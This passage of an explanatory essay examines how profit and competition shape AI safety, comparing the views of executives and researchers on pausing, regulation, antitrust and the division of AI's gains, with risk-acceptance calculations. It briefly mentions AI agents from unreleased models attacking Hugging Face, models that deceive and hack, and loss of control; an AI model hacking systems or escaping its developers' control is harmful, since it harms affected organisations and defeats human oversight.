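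Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on which kinds of cooperation they accept, and they have opened an inquiry on the subject. Felstead prefers a law that orders every developer to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. He opposes a general exemption from antitrust law. The accounting firm has reason to agree, since developers that meet to discuss safety could also discuss what to charge for AI. Gan also distinguishes rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

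### Whether regulation protects the leaders

Regulation can also weaken competition by burdening small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million, but only 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. California and New York therefore apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups say this threshold does not spare them the burden.

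Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all help Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt what it already does. A limit on the industry's pace could also keep the leading company ahead. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Both would hold back companies that offer cheaper alternatives to Claude.

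But other parts of his proposal would cost Anthropic money. A waiting period hurts a company most when it has just built the best model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's position that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted only to protect itself would more likely ask for one weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei's proposal can serve both the public and Anthropic, which is a good reason for people without a stake in the company to write the details.

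### Rivals abroad

An American law can't regulate a developer that works and sells only in China. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies only if they offer their models in Europe. The best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind the best American model on sale, and Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the most capable AI by at least its full length. Chinese developers could catch up during that delay if they kept up their pace.

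Amodei thinks the United States can slow its AI development and stay ahead if it also blocks chip sales to China, stops Chinese companies from renting foreign data centers, and protects its models from theft and distillation. This is more plausible if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, because they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

Lifland doubts that it would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead, so China would have to slow down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about slowing down, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible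 nor desirable. So far, the two governments have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them respond to an accident but would not limit what either side may build.

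## Where researchers and executives stand

People who want slower AI progress, such as Amodei and Lifland, still disagree about a pause. Those who expect AI to create great wealth disagree just as sharply about who will get it. Most prominent figures hold one of four positions, and some combine parts of two.

### Give everyone the technology quickly

Many executives think the best way to stop a few people from capturing the gains is to give everyone access to AI. They expect rivals to copy each other's advances and prices to fall, so that small firms can soon afford tools that only large ones had. They also expect wide access to make AI safer, because no company or government would have a system that nobody else could match.

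Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, made the fullest case for giving everyone powerful AI in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they ought to lose, but if both sides had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about hacking, since defenders could use AI to repair their systems. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X in August 2025 that the leading models had similar abilities and none was pulling far ahead of the others.

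The steep fall in AI prices supports their claim about customers. Their argument about safety is weaker, because lawyers face each other in court, but no opposing side cancels out a pathogen. Zuckerberg replies that people have long been able to make harmful compounds and have rarely done so, and that governments should control the physical materials. He would change course if harmful examples appeared, but the first example could already do serious harm.

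Zuckerberg expects plenty of work for people because computing will stay limited, so its owners will use it for valuable inventions before they use it to replace staff. He is counting on this scarcity to protect wages, but also on computing being cheap enough to share. Suppose AI could prepare a tax return with $20 of computing. An accountant could hardly charge more than $20 for the same return. If drug designers bid up the price of computing until the return cost $500, the accountant could charge $500, but AI would no longer be cheap for everyone.

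Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also expects AI to create more work than it destroys. In a September 2026 interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, he said that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40 billion to $50 billion a year, according to *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese account by 董静. If that is right, the rent covers the construction cost in 12 to 15 months, before electricity and other running costs. Returns that high are a sign of scarcity, and competition hasn't yet brought them down.

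Huang treats safety as an engineering problem. He thinks AI developers put about 80% of their effort into making models more capable and 20% into checking them, and that they should gradually reverse that ratio. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he supports outside auditors and says a company that can't control its models shouldn't release them. But that rule wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the models involved. Huang also said that a laboratory that can't make its technology safe should close. That rule would have covered the attack if somebody had the power to enforce it.

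All these people have money at stake, or work for companies that do. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and opposes rules that would delay American releases by a month. He also wants developers to be free to train models on answers from rivals' models, which helps any company that is behind. OpenAI needs many more paying customers. *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) cites a November 2025 HSBC estimate that OpenAI would not make a profit before 2030 and might need more than $207 billion to support its growth.

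### Stay at the front to influence the others

Amodei agrees that competition can be dangerous, writing in his September 2026 essay that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". But he thinks that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build AI carefully and start a race to the top.

Amodei also considers the harm of waiting. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is in a similar position. Axios reports that he has warned about "race conditions" and said in early 2025 that safe development would "require everybody to come together", while his company remained one of the main competitors.

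Anthropic's founders own a great deal of its stock, so they have an obvious interest in concluding that the company should keep going. Critics also suspect its warnings about AI. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would hurt startups. Anthropic called its own technology dangerous when it was about to sell shares, and investors bought them anyway. In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky says that people saw a last chance to make money "before something even worse happens". The warnings may not have hurt Anthropic much, though this doesn't make them insincere.

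Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, told Kennedy that he was glad Anthropic talked about the dangers, but he wasn't convinced that the company should press on in case China gets there first. He asked whether people who might work there should join the company that worries most about safety and hope it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway?"

In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer in October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), another pioneer of the field, tells researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He rejects the claim that each company must build advanced AI before the others because only it will behave morally. He thinks none of them is ready to build such AI safely.

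The letter could backfire if only a few people follow it, because a company that loses its most careful staff loses the people most likely to object to a risky release. A mass departure would give staff more leverage, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023 when nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Bengio is also recruiting researchers for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

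### Make governments step in

Hinton thinks AI will make most people poorer if companies are left to themselves. In a September 2025 interview with the Financial Times, quoted in *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2025), he predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and soaring profits. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. His reasoning applies even to well-meaning executives, because a company that keeps staff it no longer needs is at a disadvantage against its competitors.

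Two months later, in a discussion with Senator Sanders, Hinton said that companies were investing roughly $1 trillion in chips and data centers, and that one of the main ways to earn it back was to sell AI that does people's work more cheaply. According to Fore, Hinton concluded that "these guys are really betting on AI replacing a lot of workers."

The accounting firm pays its AI supplier a third of the wages it saves. At that rate, suppliers would have to replace $3 trillion of wages for their revenue to match a $1 trillion investment. Over five years, that is $600 billion a year, or about 5% of what US workers earn. The figure would be higher if it included running costs and profit, and lower if it included revenue from foreign customers and from tools that help people without replacing them. So $1 trillion of investment is a bet on replacing many workers, but it doesn't by itself imply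 massive unemployment. The industry's commitments have since grown well beyond $1 trillion.

Bengio also distrusts private incentives when it comes to safety. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but a result of the companies' choices. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he says the companies could slow down now, but advises governments not to count on it. He wants governments to license frontier AI, as they license medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance. Three weeks later, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can hack.

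Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the pressure they complain about. He told Axios in March 2026 that they could have turned their voluntary promises into law years ago and had instead stalled regulation. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. His criticism fits Anthropic less well in late 2026, now that Amodei has asked for a law with some expensive rules, though Congress hasn't passed one.

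Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark don't depend on selling AI, but they aren't wholly disinterested. Tegmark's institute campaigns for regulation, and Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, would probably attract more public money if governments shared his fears. Hinton sold his AI company to Google and worked there for a decade, so some of his wealth came from the industry he criticizes.

### Build AI that helps workers

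Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want AI that makes people's skills more valuable. They accept that profit can push AI in a bad direction, but they worry most about the work AI is replacing now. They and other scholars object to the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, because that idea makes present choices about jobs look unimportant.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that promises of paradise and warnings of extinction both exaggerate what AI can do and draw attention away from people it is already harming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time for ordinary laws and institutions to adapt.

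These scholars don't earn their living from AI developers, although most have written popular books arguing their case. Events have challenged their position more than the others. In a paper published in January 2025, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add between 1.1% and 1.6% to US GDP over ten years. In the Anthropic Institute's most modest scenario, the gain reaches the top of that range by the start of 2030. The attack on Hugging Face by agents also makes it hard to treat loss of control as a distraction.

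Acemoglu's case for helping workers doesn't depend on the low estimate, though. The more tasks AI can do, the more income depends on the choice between automating a job and improving it. The case would weaken if AI could do whole jobs better without a person, since a firm would then have to give up profit to keep a person involved.

Some executives have adopted similar language. Zuckerberg says that "invention, not automation" will be AI's greatest contribution. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". But the first goal they list is an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI to do a significant part of OpenAI's own research by March 2028.

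### Musk and Gates

Elon Musk and Bill Gates expect AI to replace far more work than Zuckerberg or Huang do. In an October 2025 post that Senator Sanders later read on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025), Musk wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs and that "working will be optional". He promises a "universal high income" that would give everyone access to abundant goods and services. In 2024, he asked whether life would still have meaning if computers and robots did everything better than people (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

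A high income for everyone would be very expensive. Paying every US adult the accountant's old salary of $60,000 a year would take about half of GDP, and still well over a third if AI made the economy a third larger. The promise could still come true if AI made goods so cheap that a small payment bought a great deal, though scarce land would keep housing in popular cities expensive. Hinton raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that a basic income "won't deal with human dignity", because people value having a job.

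Like Zuckerberg, Musk expects abundance to reach everyone. Hinton says Musk also shares his fear that AI could take over. Musk's conduct doesn't fit either view very well. In 2023, he signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and launched xAI the same year. In 2026, he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down while his company SpaceX was renting computing power to Anthropic. Tesla, which he also runs, is developing robots to do people's work.

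Gates is closer to the people who want governments to act. In 2017, he proposed taxing robots that take people's jobs. He co-founded Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, so he is one of the few people in this debate to propose a tax that could fall on his own industry. In February 2025, he said on *The Tonight Show* that the world would not need humans "for most things".

### Who has changed their mind

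| Person | Earlier view | More recent view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | Didn't know whether AI's risks outweighed its benefits (December 2025) | People might have been better off never developing AI (November 2026) |
| Bengio | Played down colleagues' warnings, until ChatGPT came out | No company is ready to build the most powerful AI safely (October 2026) |
| Amodei | Slowing down made little sense in 2023 | Developers must slow down (September 2026) |
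| Huang | Developers that feel out of control should pace themselves (August 2026) | There is no chance that AI ends the world by 2030 (September 2026) |

The two most recent statements are in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) and Bengio's letter. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) describes Huang's change of tone. Huang's two statements don't strictly conflict, since a developer can lose control of a model without ending the world, but the second is much better for chip sales.

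Amodei attributes his change of position to what AI can now do. He compares studying the safety of 2023 models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means he concluded that Anthropic should slow down only after it had reached the front of the field. Google joined Altman and Musk in supporting his call, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026).

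Altman's view is harder to place, because he has been worried about the same things throughout but has not always acted accordingly. In February 2025, he wrote on his blog that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up" (reproduced in Kowatek, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely*, 2025). In April 2026, he called OpenAI's early fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". By June, he and Pachocki wanted an international organization that could slow AI development when necessary. Yet in July, he argued for quickly releasing OpenAI's latest model.

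Bengio told researchers that the heads of the big AI companies do not act as if they believe they have a choice. This criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI held back Astra and Anthropic has delayed its next model. It is fairer when executives make promises that require little of them. Zuckerberg says that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to release superintelligence, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria. But he controls the company, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

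Love of their work can distort people's judgment, as money can. Bengio says he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Huang and Hinton have argued publicly about radiologists. In 2016, Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Huang points out that AI now helps radiologists handle more cases, which brings hospitals more revenue and increases demand for radiologists. Hinton was wrong about them, and in June 2025 he made a point similar to Huang's, saying that if doctors became five times as efficient, people would get five times as much care. The two still disagree about how many other jobs resemble medicine. Patients may want five times as much care, but the accounting firm's clients don't want five times as many tax returns. Economists can test this one occupation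 at a time by tracking whether employment falls as AI makes the work cheaper.

How long a lead lasts is also an empirical question, and the answer affects both how the gains are divided and how dangerous a race would be. Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months, which should keep prices low. He also warns that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much from the same computing power and leave everyone else behind. He concludes that Meta and others must build such AI too, which gives him a reason to join the race even though he argues for spreading power.

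Nobody can yet measure the chance of catastrophe. Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, and Huang calls such figures "not grounded on science". Huang has a point, since Hinton's number is a personal judgment, but Huang's estimate of zero has no better data behind it. Hinton admits that he is unsure. He predicted massive unemployment in a 2025 interview, but in the same interview he said that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly".

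### Disagreements about values

Even if researchers and executives agreed on the size of the risk, they could still disagree about how much to accept. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hinton's reply to Huang that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. A healthy passenger can wait for the next bus, but a dying patient might accept a 10% risk of death from an operation. Amodei's story about his father is closer to the patient's case.

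Whether to delay advanced AI is partly a question of fact and partly one of values. As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI could prevent a third of the about 60 million deaths each year, so that a year's delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, whenever it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Research might eventually show how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, but it can't show whether the people who would have lived in later centuries should count too. Anyone who counts them would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction.

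The patient also chooses the operation, whereas most people have no say in how fast AI develops. Zuckerberg would let individual users decide what to do with AI, and Huang would hold each company responsible for its own products. Amodei wants a law and has helped to outline it. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". Altman agrees in principle that AI companies shouldn't make the key decisions by themselves, but he and a few other executives are making them until governments act.

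## How these concerns rank among AI safety priorities

People who work on AI safety have limited time, money and political influence, so they must prioritize. The profit motive clearly belongs on their list of priorities because it affects how carefully companies build AI. It is less clear whether the division of the gains from AI belongs there too.

### Whether the division of gains can wait

The argument for treating the division of AI profits separately from safety is that governments can correct it later. A government that fails to tax AI profits in 2030 can tax them in 2035, when most of the wealth will still exist, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The two problems also need different skills. Many economists, unions and tax officials already work on the division of income, while few people know how to tell whether a model would escape its developer's control. A safety researcher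 who switched to tax policy would add little there and leave even fewer people working on safety.

Waiting does harm that later help can't undo, since an accountant who loses a job at 55 and gets help at 60 can't recover the five years between. Help may also never come. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, found six speakers who expected AI to widen inequality. They reasoned that fixing this takes deliberate redistribution, which is difficult and often doesn't happen. But most political problems are like this, so an unequal division of AI's gains would rank with a catastrophe only if it removed people's power to change it later.

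### How people could lose the power to correct it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies and governments as AI replaces their work. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can run without human work. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers who will obey and officials who carry out the law. If AI did all of this, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, as each company or ministry replaces people because its rivals are doing so.

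In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money have less reason to educate their people or keep them healthy, because they don't depend on taxing people's work. But such governments differ greatly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onward. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

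Drago and Laine cite other researchers' explanation that some autocrats share oil money because they fear a revolt. AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear. Norway shares its oil money because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, although AI might replace a country's police and civil service, which oil never did.

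Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil. As a rough test, suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of capital income. With a labor share of 60%, wages provide 69% of its revenue from these two taxes. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, wages would still provide 55%. The labor share would have to fall to about 18% for capital to provide three-quarters. On this measure, governments would depend on workers for years after mass layoffs began.

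If a catastrophe unfolded gradually, people would probably use the time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest or a political backlash. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it is also a reason to act early, because resistance works best while employers and governments still need people.

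Redistribution can even make people more dependent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if citizens live on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes, the government gains power over them. Owning shares leaves people less dependent than receiving a benefit that officials can cancel, though a government can seize shares too. If the disempowerment argument is right, safety researchers should care most about who controls votes, soldiers and property, and less about whether workers get 50% or 60% of income.

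### Whether wealth buys weaker rules

Rich companies can also spend their profits on weakening safety laws. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which influenced governments and public attitudes for decades. Suppose a law would delay a model by three months and cost its developer $5 billion in sales, but prevent $10 billion of expected harm to the public. The developer would gain by spending up to $5 billion to stop the law. The harm comes to about $30 per American, which is too little for most people to organize a campaign over.

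In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. A year later, California passed the milder SB 53. These events fit the capture argument but don't prove it, because some academics and members of Congress also opposed the first bill. And in June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models despite the company's wealth.

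Sharing the gains would do little about regulatory capture. If the government taxed the developer's profit at 25%, the developer would still have up to $3.75 billion at stake. Limits on political spending, and regulators who don't hope for a job in the industry, would help more. Capture belongs among safety priorities, but it is a weak argument for including income redistribution among them.

### How much risk people would accept

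The last argument is about consent. If a few owners get the gains while everyone bears the risk, most people should want more caution than the owners do.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models AI as raising consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but bringing a one-time chance that everyone dies. How much risk is worth taking depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is about 1, a person values each doubling of consumption equally and would accept up to a 35% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and the limit falls to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would then justify a risk of only 7.1%.

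For γ = 2, the value of a person's future is proportional to

U = 7c ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

where c is the person's present consumption compared with the US average, m the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and g the growth of the person's own consumption. The 0.01 discounts the future, and the 7 reflects Jones's estimate that an average American values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. The highest acceptable risk is

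1 − (U without AI ÷ U with AI)

For an average person with a 1% chance of dying each year, U is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, which gives 4.9%.

Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. The table applies the formula to people who start with different amounts and gain different amounts.

| Consumption today | Own growth stays at 2% | Own growth rises to 3% | Own growth rises to 10% | Growth stays at 2%, but the yearly chance of dying halves |
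| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the average | 0% | 3.2% | 10% | 27% |
| Average | 0% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 26% |
| Ten times the average | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 25% |

The consent argument works across the table's middle row. An average person who shares fully in the boom would accept ten times the risk the table gives for a rich person with the same growth, and one who gets nothing from it should accept no risk. But real owners are in the bottom row. They already live well, so more money adds little to lives they would hate to lose. A worker on half the average, whose growth rises only from 2% to 3%, should accept six times as much risk as an owner whose growth rises to 10%. The owner would accept more risk than the worker only if the worker got almost none of the gain.

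Owners may still be more willing to gamble for other reasons. Jones (2025) wonders in a set of slides whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. An owner with ten times the average consumption and a γ of 1 would accept a risk of about 30%. The formula also leaves out power, fame and the wish to make history.

The last column matters more than the rest of the table. Gains in lifespan don't diminish in value the way gains in consumption do, so even someone who gains no income should accept a risk of up to about 26% if AI halves the death rate. If only the rich could afford the new treatments, the worker's limit would fall back to zero while the owner's stayed at 25%. On these numbers, people's consent should depend far more on access to the treatments than on how the money is distributed.

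None of these percentages is reliable enough to guide policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a similar method with different assumptions, including growth of 30% and a risk aversion of 1.5, and finds a limit of about 0.0028%. Both models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The direction of the argument is more reliable, and it complicates the case for adding redistribution to AI safety. Sharing the gains with the public gives people a reason to accept more danger, even though splitting the prize among companies can make them less eager to race.

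Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American. In most versions of the model, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety, even without counting future generations. That is more than $300 billion for the US, over four times Anthropic's annual revenue. The extra output in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would cover both this spending and compensation for cognitive workers, so safety and redistribution compete for politicians' attention much more than for money.

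### Whether to work on companies or laws

People who think profit endangers safety disagree about what to do. Some AI policy analysts argue that company structures and internal safety rules deserve little attention. In their view, a developer that gave up too much profit would lose its funding, its chips and then its staff, so only companies that pursue profit stay at the frontier. They expect these companies to keep safety promises only until doing so becomes expensive, and they worry that lawmakers can take such promises as evidence that no law is needed. These analysts would focus on legislation and treat the companies' policy teams as lobbyists. They still support technical safety research inside companies, because it often improves the product too.

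Others answer that companies don't maximize profit so strictly. A developer in a strong position can give up some profit to be more careful, and many of the people who run AI companies worry about the risks themselves. A company that breaks a public promise may also lose customers and staff, and a court may find the promise deceptive.

The record supports the pessimists' distrust of company promises. Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and OpenAI abolished its profit cap, when each became a burden. But the companies' decisions support the pessimists' critics, since companies that cared only about the next quarter's sales would hardly have restricted Mythos Preview or held back Astra. Insiders also make decisions that no regulator sees in time, such as OpenAI's restart of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

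Promises have failed for the most expensive safety measures, such as a long delay, which favors requiring those measures by law. Until a law gives outsiders access to the computers where developers train and test models, careful people inside the companies remain the only ones who can object before something goes wrong.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

People also disagree about whether catastrophic risk already gets too much attention. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Critics such as Bender and Hanna argue that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful.

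*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into two steps: talk of extinction causes something, such as more investment in AI, and that effect draws effort away from present harms. The paper casts doubt on both steps. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that the boom then made more people worry about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the US and Britain saw either five headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or no headlines. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They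 did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

Participants only read five headlines once, which is a mild test, and they don't award research grants or write laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether catastrophic risk crowds out other subjects in funding and regulation. At least one institution has changed its focus. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage but keeping jobs and human autonomy. They say that their report complements a United Nations panel with a broader remit.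 This division of labor is sensible if the panel covers the subjects they dropped, but otherwise the narrower scope draws attention away from those subjects.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods lead voters to distrust official warnings, governments will find it harder to respond to a real danger. The same commercial pressure can also produce both kinds of harm. A company that ignores its testers' doubts about a flattering chatbot may also ignore their doubts about a model that can hack.

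### What experts and the public put first

The public worries more about present harms than existential ones. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equal in impact if they happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to move them to act. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. A campaign for AI safety might therefore win more support by talking about jobs, but the resulting laws might then be about jobs too.

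Experts disagree about how to rank these concerns. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. When asked about the top misconception, one said the most pressing risk at present was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people imagine rogue AI and overlook slow damage to society, a view close to that of Kulveit and colleagues.

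*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks, including inequality and catastrophe. One question was how likely AI was to cause "extreme income inequality" in the next decade or two, for example by creating great wealth that goes overwhelmingly to people who are already very rich. Another was about terrorists using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and wanted slower AI development.

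Surveys like these show what people fear, which only partly determines their priorities. The 2024 survey measured impact on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A voter could give the top score to both a very unequal society and an attack that killed millions, and still want the government to prevent the attack first.
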